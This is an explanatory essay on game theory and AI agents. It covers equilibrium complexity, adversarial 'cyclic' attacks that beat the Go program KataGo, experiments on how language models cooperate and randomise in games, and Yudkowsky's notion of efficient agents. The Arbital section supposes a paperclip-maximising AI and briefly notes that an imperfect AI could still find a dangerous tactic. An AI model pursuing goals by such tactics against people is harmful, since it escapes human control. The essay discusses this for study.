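A chess game of 40 moves a side has about 35^80, or 10^123, possible lines of play, and ideal pruning still leaves about 10^62 to search. An exhaustive search is therefore infeasible, but programs keep getting stronger because looking four half-moves further than an opponent is a great advantage.

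Even Go on a small 9×9 board shows only partial convergence. The forum post *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announced a collection of computer-analysed openings about 70% larger than the previous edition. The great majority of lines that the previous edition treated as draws were still rated as draws, but the evaluations of some other variations changed a lot.

### What complexity theory adds

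The work of solving a two-player zero-sum game grows only polynomially with the game's size n, roughly like n² or n³ rather than 2^n. The size depends on how the game is written down. Leduc hold'em, an artificial poker game with six cards, has just 288 decision points but more than 10^86 complete strategies, even counting only those that don't randomise. A table of all those strategies would be too large to build, but methods that work directly on the tree of possible moves don't need one. In chess, even the tree is astronomically large, so a method can be efficient relative to the tree's size and still never finish.

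More computing power is less likely to produce near-ideal play in general two-player games, where both sides may gain or lose together. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Researchers soon extended the result to three players and then to two, as Chen, Deng and Teng recount in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same underlying reason that every finite game has an equilibrium.

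A puzzle illustrates that reason. Imagine a huge but finite set of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. You start at a point that has an arrow out but none in, and follow the arrows. You can never return to a point you have visited, because the start has no arrow in and you have already used the only arrow into every other point on your path. Since the number of points is finite, the path must end. But it may pass through an enormous number of points first, and nobody knows a shortcut to the end that always works.

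"Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD, which most researchers think is impossible. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, even when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows.

The theorem is about the hardest games of each size, as size grows without limit. It implies that no agent, however capable, is likely to have a method that quickly finds an equilibrium in every large game. It doesn't imply that any particular game is hard, and a person can find both equilibria of the up-down game in a few seconds. Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that people who cite the existence of equilibria in debates about free markets should also consider how hard equilibria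 are to find.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Superhuman play and perfect play are different standards. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. Researchers can check for this in Connect Four with an exact solver, but no such solver exists for Go on the full 19×19 board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained programs to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

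KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its internal numbers. Their program, the adversary, started from random play and trained only on games against frozen copies of KataGo. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the adversary improved, it faced later versions of KataGo and then versions that searched more.

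An early adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

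This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a circle like rock, paper and scissors. Other researchers had argued that such circles become rare in real games as skill increases.

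If each side plays Black equally often, the fair win rate in Go is 50%. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore shows that its exploitability at that setting is at least about 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Because Go involves no chance, even one losing error that an opponent can always force would give a program the maximum exploitability. The effort needed to find a winning attack is therefore as informative as the win rate, and KataGo took surprisingly little effort to beat.

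KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. This stopped the original adversary, but the adversary regained much of its success after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them. For the other, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table shows the results at 65,536 visits per move.

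| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All of these attackers used variants of the cyclic attack, which a human can easily defend against. The defences did increase the computing power that attacks required, and one attacker that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that faces only copies of itself may never explore positions that neither copy tends to create. The poker algorithm avoided this problem because it went through every decision point, including those that good players rarely reach.

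KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play than with the cyclic attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul while receiving a two-stone handicap in every game, as reported in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The handicap was worth roughly 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin had studied the program for months, but said after the match that he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Years earlier, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team had given a KataGo program a nine-stone handicap and won, using the cyclic attack without computer help.

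## Do more capable language models play more like the theory says?

The Go and poker programs in the previous section each played a game their developers had built them for. A language model can attempt any game described to it in words, and researchers have used this to compare models with people and with the predictions of game theory. Their results look contradictory unless one separates four abilities. The first is computing a game's equilibrium, and the second is choosing the equilibrium strategy after computing it. The third is producing each action at the right rate when that strategy is random. If the opponent departs from the equilibrium, the best reply is often a different strategy, and finding it requires the fourth ability, predicting what that opponent will do.

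Language models change quickly, and most of those in the experiments below are older than the ones now in use.

### Clear games and predictable opponents

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models in experiments that other researchers had designed for people. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Of these, o1, R1 and Claude 3.7 are reasoning models, which their developers trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

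In one experiment that used rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs, both people and language models showed the three moves about equally often, which is not the equilibrium. A draw earned each player 2 points, a win 3 and a loss 1, except that rock against scissors earned 4 and left the loser with 0. In equilibrium, each player shows rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, and every move earns an average of 2 points against that mix. Against someone who shows each move a third of the time, always showing rock earns an average of (2 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 2.33.

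Each model also played three matches of 50 rounds against each of two simple programs. After a win, one program usually repeated its move, while the other usually switched to the move its last one would have beaten. The table shows how many points ahead of the program each player finished, on average.

| Player | Against the program that repeats a winning move | Against the program that switches after a win |
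|---|---|---|
| People | +6.3 | +24.7 |
| GPT-4o | +36.0 | −23.3 |
| o1 | +24.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.7 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +15.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | +18.0 | +13.3 |

One habit explains much of this pattern. After a loss, most of the models tended to switch to the move that their losing move would have beaten. Suppose a model loses with scissors to the program's rock and switches to paper. It then beats the first program, which repeats rock, but loses again to the second, which switches to scissors. People adapted to the second program, but the models hardly did.

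Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do well when a game has a clear solution and struggle when they have to infer an opponent's strategy. They base the second claim on o1 and R1, which each played three matches against the second program. Claude 3.7, which also reasoned before answering, was the only model to beat both programs.

The game with a clear solution was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperated, each got 65 points, and if both defected, each got 35. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single-round game. The reasoning models o1 and R1 never cooperated in the single-round game, while the other four models cooperated between 12.5% and 37.5% of the time.

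In another version, a simulated die roll after each round gave the match a 75% chance of continuing. A player can then threaten to defect for the rest of the match if the other ever defects. Against that threat, cooperating throughout earns 65 points a round for an expected four rounds, or 260. Defecting at once earns 100 in the first round and then 35 a round for an expected three more, or 205. So if both players make this threat, cooperating throughout is an equilibrium, and both earn more than if they always defected. Yet o1 cooperated only 4.3% of the time and R1 0.8%.

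Later models are much better at reading an opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the openly available GPT OSS 120B, all released in 2025. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of 15 rock-paper-scissors programs, whose patterns a player could track and exploit. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people in an earlier study, and against more complicated programs. Equilibrium play would have won only a third of the rounds. Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who worked out the rule could win about nine rounds in ten.

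Wang and colleagues also had an AI system write short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program that best predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's behaviour than the one that best predicted people. The team worked at Google, which makes two of the four models. Still, the experiment makes the pessimistic half of Zheng and colleagues' conclusion out of date, at least for rock-paper-scissors.

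Wins against other players don't measure distance from equilibrium, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Public rankings of models have the same limit. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), for example, rates language models over ten games with Elo scores, which rise with wins and fall with losses.

### Why the equilibrium guess loses to people

In the guessing game, where the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins, the only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, people's first guesses averaged 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. Someone who correctly worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would have lost to anyone who named a number from 1 to 48, so 0 was a poor choice against these opponents.

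With only two players, the equilibrium guess of 0 is also a best reply to any opponent. If the guesses are a and b, the target is two thirds of their average, or (a + b)/3. This is below the midpoint, (a + b)/2, so the lower guess is always closer and 0 can never lose. With many players, 0 is correct only if the others guess low too. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses earlier data on people playing the two-player version, in which only 11.9% of students and 37.7% of professionals at conferences on decision-making named 0.

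Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested whether models make this distinction. He asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a guess in the many-player game, and told them their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Each model answered 50 times under each description, for 4,200 answers in all. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were released in 2025.

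Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, with a median guess of 0 against AIs and 20 against humans. Since 20 is close to the 24.5 that would have won Nagel's game, these models could find the equilibrium and also depart from it when that was the better play. Most of the other seven were older or smaller. Whoever the opponents were, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 Nano typically guessed 0. Judged only by distance from equilibrium, GPT-4.1 Nano would look closest to the ideal player against humans, although it would have lost.

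Kim reads the results as evidence that advanced models are self-aware. Many textbooks cover the game and its results with people, so a simpler explanation is that the models recalled that experts name 0 and ordinary people name about 20. The models also only answered a question about the game, without playing anyone.

Those 28 models differ in many ways besides capability. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six sizes of one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 2024, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Teo also varied the randomness of the output, the numerical precision, the amount of training in following instructions, and the wording of the prompt, for a total of 360 combinations.

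Teo reports that guesses fell as models grew, which would mean that larger models reason more steps ahead. The evidence is thin, because the order held only after he set aside two of the six sizes, and only at three of the five randomness settings. Four models would come out in a given order by chance once in 24 times. One of the two he set aside, the 3-billion-parameter model, guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were stored at low precision and about 44.5 at higher precision. The other, the largest model, guessed 44.44 at every setting. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, which is one of the upper limits in the argument for naming 0 but not a sensible forecast of what anyone will guess.

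Teo concludes that these models are static level-k players, who reason only a fixed number of steps ahead. He argues that training ties a certain number of steps to a type of game, and that the model uses that number every round instead of learning from the play. This may describe small models from 2024, but it fits poorly with the later models that tracked 15 different opponents at rock-paper-scissors.

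### Are more capable models more selfish?

Teo also greatly overstates the studies he cites when he says they show that capable models play more deterministically and more selfishly, in line with equilibrium.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 matches of ten rounds, using games in which each player has two options. Larger models generally scored higher. GPT-4 did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because it never returned to cooperating after its opponent defected. When an opponent defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the match, which is the highest-scoring reply to such an opponent. GPT-4 did worse in a game where both players want to meet but prefer different places, because it failed to match an opponent that alternated between the two.

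The study can't show that capability makes play more deterministic, because Akata and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which makes the weak models deterministic as well. Simple changes to the prompt also altered the result. For example, GPT-4 started to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The journal version, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), added human opponents and confirmed the contrast between strong play in self-interested games and weak play in coordination games.

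*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes the best case that more capable models are more selfish. Li and Shirado compared models with and without reasoning in four families, all from 2024 or early 2025, and ran each model 100 times on each of six games. The games included a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a four-player public goods game, in which each player either kept some points or gave them to a common pot that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player got back only half of what she gave, so a player who cares only about her own points keeps everything. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

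| Model without reasoning, and with it | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

Reasoning made cooperation collapse in two model families. Claude 3.7 barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. Li and Shirado also had a single model, GPT-4o, split its decision into different numbers of steps, which it wrote itself. Its cooperation fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen. In one trial, though, GPT-4o wrote a step instructing itself to ensure its self-interest, so some of the effect may come from the content of the steps.

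Groups of four also played ten rounds. Groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, while groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players whose contributions it shared. Selfish ideal players would produce the same pattern in a single round, since each earns more by keeping her points, but all of them earn less than if everyone had contributed.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested far more models, 25 from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 games, the study found no single trend in cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Across Google's, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8%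 in Gemini 3 Flash. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

Theory predicts defection in the last round of a match, when nobody can punish it. Only some of Affonso's models switched to defecting in that round, although Teo writes that the models did so in general. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten, whereas people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

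In Affonso's comparison of small and large models, the nine large models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of model, game and strategy, while the small models also played each other. Many models cooperate only with opponents who cooperate, so some of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models may come from the difference in opponents.

Teo's own data also count against a simple rise in selfishness, since on one measure the larger models acted more like people. In his public goods game, each token a player gave returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. He told the models what the others gave on average and measured how much more a model gave for each extra token from them. At one middle setting of randomness, the figure was 0.18 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.27 with 7 billion and 0.57 with 32 billion. It is 0.5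 to 0.7 among people who match others' contributions, and 0 for a selfish ideal player, who gives nothing whatever the others do.

Cooperation is also weak evidence about rationality, because the ideal player's preferences must be coherent but need not be selfish. They can include the other player's welfare. Suppose Ann and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator 10. Ann values each of Bob's points at 0.7 of her own. If Bob cooperates, cooperating is worth 65 + 0.7 × 65 = 110.5 to her, and defecting is worth 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 107. If Bob defects, cooperating is worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80, and defecting is worth 35 + 0.7 × 35 = 59.5. She should cooperate in either case, including in the last round. A model that cooperates to the end may be reasoning badly or may have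 preferences like Ann's, and we can't tell which from its cooperation rate alone.

### Computing a random strategy without carrying it out

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) tested the newest models in this literature. They are Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with three models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. None of the six is its developer's most capable model.

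Foster used a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. Ann again wants a match. The table shows one of the games, with Ann's prize first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Ann plays top half the time, because Bob then averages $15 whichever side he picks. Bob plays left an eighth of the time, because Ann then averages $18.75 whichever row she picks. If her $80 prize were $20, Bob would play left half the time, and Ann would still play top half the time. Changing Ann's prize therefore changes only Bob's equilibrium strategy. This surprises most people, who play top far more often when the prize is large.

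With the $80 prize, each of the six models played "top" in 95% to 99.7% of answers when it reasoned first, similar to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. An opponent who knows this can always play "right". He then earns about $20 a game instead of $15, and Ann earns about $10 instead of $18.75.

Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that all 16 answers from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 in Bob's role derived the correct equilibrium mix, then gave a reason for picking one action. In one answer, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium but had to pick one action.

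Foster tested whether models can randomise at a given rate without having to work out the rate themselves. He removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as a third, and the other letter otherwise. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 954 of 960 answers. Qwen3.8 did worse when it reasoned first, missing the target probability by an average of 18.4 percentage points over nine targets, compared with 9.1 when it answered immediately. This is better evidence than Akata and colleagues' that reasoning makes models more deterministic, which in this test moves them away from the ideal player, who can randomise at any rate.

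Showing the models their previous choices didn't solve the problem. When Foster asked for a 50–50 mix in runs of ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 runs. Fair coin flips would split evenly in about 12 of them.

With a tool that returned a random number, all six models came within 1 to 3 percentage points of the target probabilities on average, about as close as a perfect randomiser would come in samples of that size. But in the game itself, some models used the tool much less when the prize grew. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when all prizes were balanced and in 7% when Ann's prize was larger. An opponent who learned the habits of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron or Gemini could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Foster found no reliable gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most decisions.

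Foster's results also cast doubt on Affonso's finding that models approximate the equilibrium in ordinary matching pennies. Affonso shuffled the order of the options in each round, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored close to the equilibrium's 50%. In Foster's balanced game, Gemma 4 picked the first option in all 1,440 of its answers in Ann's role, and its overall average was still exactly half.

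### Memory, wording and imaginary money

Many of these tests use famous games, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to earlier tests because games like the Prisoner's Dilemma appear thousands of times in training text. In one of its experiments, models trained to find equilibria had to solve three-by-three games hidden in twelve-by-twelve tables. One kind of trained model succeeded about 95% of the time when a rational player would rule out the extra options one after another, but the models failed when the extra options had random payoffs. The models had learned something more general than a list of answers, but it worked only on tables with a particular structure.

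Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues described a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in two ways. When they told Claude 3.5 that the match would last one round, it cooperated 37.5% of the time. When they told it that the match would continue after each round with probability zero, which means the same thing, it cooperated every time. People cooperated about 10% of the time under both descriptions. The researchers also told the models that they were university students in a research project, so the models may sometimes have been imitating a student.

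Developers also train their models to be helpful, which probably affects play. In Teo's experiment, models trained to follow instructions gave more in the first round of the public goods game than the same models without that training, and no other setting affected first-round giving more. This could explain why cooperation depends so heavily on the developer.

No one paid the models, and in most of these experiments the prizes were only numbers in the prompt. The models did respond to the numbers, as their preference for top in Foster's game shows. But Zhou and Ackerman's models did not write better when offered outcomes they ranked highly, so it's doubtful that a prize in a prompt is an incentive for a model. If it isn't, a departure from equilibrium may show only that the researchers wrote down the wrong payoffs.

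The one trend that survives these objections is better deduction. Models that reason before answering find the dominant choice in small games, and Foster's models derived the right mix after he changed the prizes, which they couldn't have done by remembering the ordinary game. The evidence on preferences is weaker, because newer models cooperate more at one developer and less at another. Models have become better at playing randomly only when they have a random-number tool and use it.

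Common knowledge has been tested the least. Kim's experiment comes closest to testing it, because it recorded what models expected of each other, and those expectations were slightly wrong. When the 21 models that distinguished between opponents were told they faced other AIs, their guesses averaged 5.4, so the winning number among them would have been about 3.6. Twelve of them usually guessed 0, and a player who guessed 4 would have beaten those twelve.

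## Is an agent ideal if we cannot find its mistakes?

Anyone who knew how AI models usually answer in the guessing game could have exploited their errors. As agents improve, people should find fewer such errors, and in some domains perhaps none. An agent whose errors people cannot find might count as ideal for practical purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out this idea in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles.

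### Two kinds of efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer in some domain if it never makes a real error there that the observer could systematically predict.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its figure will be wrong. But if an astronomer could tell beforehand that it would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower the figure itself. So if Y is the true number, A the agent's estimate and K everything the astronomer knows, her own best estimate after hearing A is simply A:

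E[Y | A, K] = A.

Yudkowsky's main comparison is with share prices. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, the price of a heavily traded share already reflects the available information. Anyone who claims to reliably and repeatedly predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of America's largest companies is almost certainly mistaken. Prices can still be badly wrong and fall sharply later, but nobody can reliably predict the fall. An error that becomes obvious only in hindsight therefore doesn't count against efficiency.

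An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the observer can think of. Yudkowsky's usual example is a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but an observer thinks of plan Y, which she expects to yield more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to her, it won't follow X unless Y has a flaw she missed or X is better than she thought.

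An amateur chess player might beat a program from 1985, or notice that it moves its queen more often than necessary. She can't find any such habit in a program from 2015. If it makes a move that looks weak to her, she should conclude that she has misjudged that move or the one she preferred.

### How rare efficient agents are

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew of an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains. Programs play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. The chess programs of the time beat every human player, but he thought a strong player could still sometimes find a better move than they did.

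Markets don't qualify as ideal agents because they set prices and don't choose strategies. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market and get a nuclear plant design at least as good as any a person could suggest. Companies do choose strategies, but a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many traders had long thought mistaken. A trader can profit from correcting a wrong price by trading, but has no such way to profit from correcting a company's policy, so the mistake can last for years.

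Chess programs have improved since then, but they still misjudge some positions that people can understand. *Diversifying AI* (2023) has a set of test positions based on one named after Roger Penrose. In the basic position, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. But pawns wall in Black's queen, rooks and king, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping its king on light squares. In one variation, Black has four extra pawns in place of two bishops, and the leading program Stockfish doesn't recognise the draw.

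*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a similar case from a computer tournament. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and rated a drawn position +7, roughly equal to being seven pawns ahead, and its rating stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. The researchers' neural network estimated a 76% chance of a draw. During those moves, anyone who recognised the draw could have predicted that Stockfish's estimates would be too high, even if she would lose every normal game against it.

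### The case for treating an efficient agent as ideal

An analyst who can't predict any of an agent's errors has no grounds for modelling it as different from an ideal player in any particular way. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a reason to expect that analysts won't be able to predict capable agents' errors. Predictable flaws make an agent perform worse, and whatever makes it capable will also tend to remove them.

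For example, in an old gambling puzzle, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose an agent with both preferences holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a random number from 00 to 99 is 90 or higher. For a penny, a trader offers to replace it with a ticket that pays $5 million if the number is 91 or higher, and the agent accepts. The trader then reveals that the first digit is 9. The original ticket is now certain to pay, while the new one has a 90% chance, so the agent pays another penny to swap back and ends up with its original ticket and two pennies less.

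An observer who knows the agent's preferences can predict this loss with a little arithmetic, and so can the agent and its developers. Training that rewards good results will also discourage the behaviour, even if the developers have never heard of the theory. The remaining errors should be those that observers can't predict or those too small to matter.

This conclusion is more modest than the one Bales criticised, because it allows the agent to be incoherent in ways that people can't foresee. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability of being true, then give a higher probability to the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because the lemma suggests a proof. This is incoherent, since two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, but an observer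 may notice the mistake only afterwards.

The argument has several admitted gaps. An agent might keep a predictable incoherence that does it no harm. Developers might produce a powerful agent by running a fixed algorithm on enormous computing power, without letting it modify itself. A training process might also produce a very capable agent yet be certain to miss one kind of error, as seems to have happened with KataGo's self-play.

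An efficient agent can also differ greatly from the ideal player in ways people cannot see. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing the paperclip AI as a time machine that checks the future result of every possible action and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that this exaggerates the AI's power, because a time machine could produce a 4,096-bit encryption key at once. The ideal player could too, when the secret key follows mathematically from a published one, but an AI could be efficient relative to all of humanity and still be unable to work out the key.

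### Knowing the result but not the moves

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If an observer could predict its every move, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. More generally, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach. The principle applies to observers with limited time, because a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, as a commenter on the article pointed out, but this would take far too long to be useful.

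An observer may still be confident about the result. *Belief in Intelligence*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but expects to arrive. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more capable, the observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome.

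Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. If she gives one move a 50% chance, another 40% and a third 10%, RandomBlue plays them with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. She should be pleased if RandomBlue plays the 10% move, but if Deep Blue plays it, she should think her position is worse than she had believed.

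A logically omniscient observer couldn't hold both views. She could multiply her probabilities for each move in each position to get the probability of every possible game, and therefore of every result. Her move probabilities are the same for both programs, so she would have to expect the same results from both. Real observers can't do this calculation. They expect Deep Blue to win because they know what it is trying to do and how well it has done before.

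This limits what an analyst gains by modelling a strong agent as ideal. In noughts and crosses, she can work out the ideal moves and predict that the agent will choose one of them. But any careful adult can play that game perfectly, so the agent is no better at it than she is. In chess, she can predict only that the agent will choose a move that preserves the value of the position, and she doesn't know which moves those are.

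### Does great strength imply efficiency?

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* ranks ability relative to people. A superhuman program always beats people, and an efficient one is so good that human advice no longer improves it. An optimal program plays perfectly, as computers have done in checkers since 2007. Chess programs seemed to become efficient around 2016, when teams of humans and computers began to lose to computers alone, though Yudkowsky asked readers for a source for this. He also noted that the order does not always hold, since a program might shock human masters with its strength and still sometimes make moves that they can see are wrong. The cyclic attack showed that KataGo is such a program.

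A commenter on Yudkowsky's main article objected that efficiency means being smarter in every way, whereas most arguments about AI concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter argued that when a system becomes efficient, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind, but it becomes harder for people to contribute anything useful.

A reply defended the concept, arguing that enough cognitive power would very plausibly produce efficiency and citing market prices and game programs as precedents. It admitted, though, that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less. It also claimed that an AI that is efficient in no domain can't matter, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. But the article describes chess programs that were far better than any human and still not efficient relative to the best players.

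The first commenter also seems right about safety. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes efficiency relative to human civilisation as sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to use any tactic a human can think of. An AI that overlooks many tactics can still find a dangerous one.

Medicine offers better evidence about strength and efficiency, because researchers can check whether a weaker human forecaster knows something that a stronger program has missed. Suppose a patient's risk score is X + U, where X is either 10 or −10 and U is either 1 or −1. The program and the doctor can both see X, but only the doctor can see U. The program always answers X, so it is always off by 1. The doctor starts from 0, adds 1 for each positive factor and subtracts 1 for each negative one, so she is always off by 9. If X is 10 and U is 1, for example, the true score is 11, the program answers 10 and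 the doctor answers 2. Yet anyone who hears both answers can work out the exact score, because when X is 10, the doctor answers 2 if U is positive and 0 if it is negative. The program is far more accurate than the doctor, but she can predict the direction of its error every time.

This example is simplified from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which develops a test for such hidden knowledge. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are nearly identical and randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors know nothing beyond the data, swapping shouldn't make their decisions less accurate on average. The test repeats the random swapping many times and counts how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

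They applied the test to emergency patients with internal bleeding, whom doctors either admitted or sent home. The standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score lacked. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found something similar with chest X-rays. Algorithms did better than doctors on average, but human judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, a group the researchers could identify in advance.

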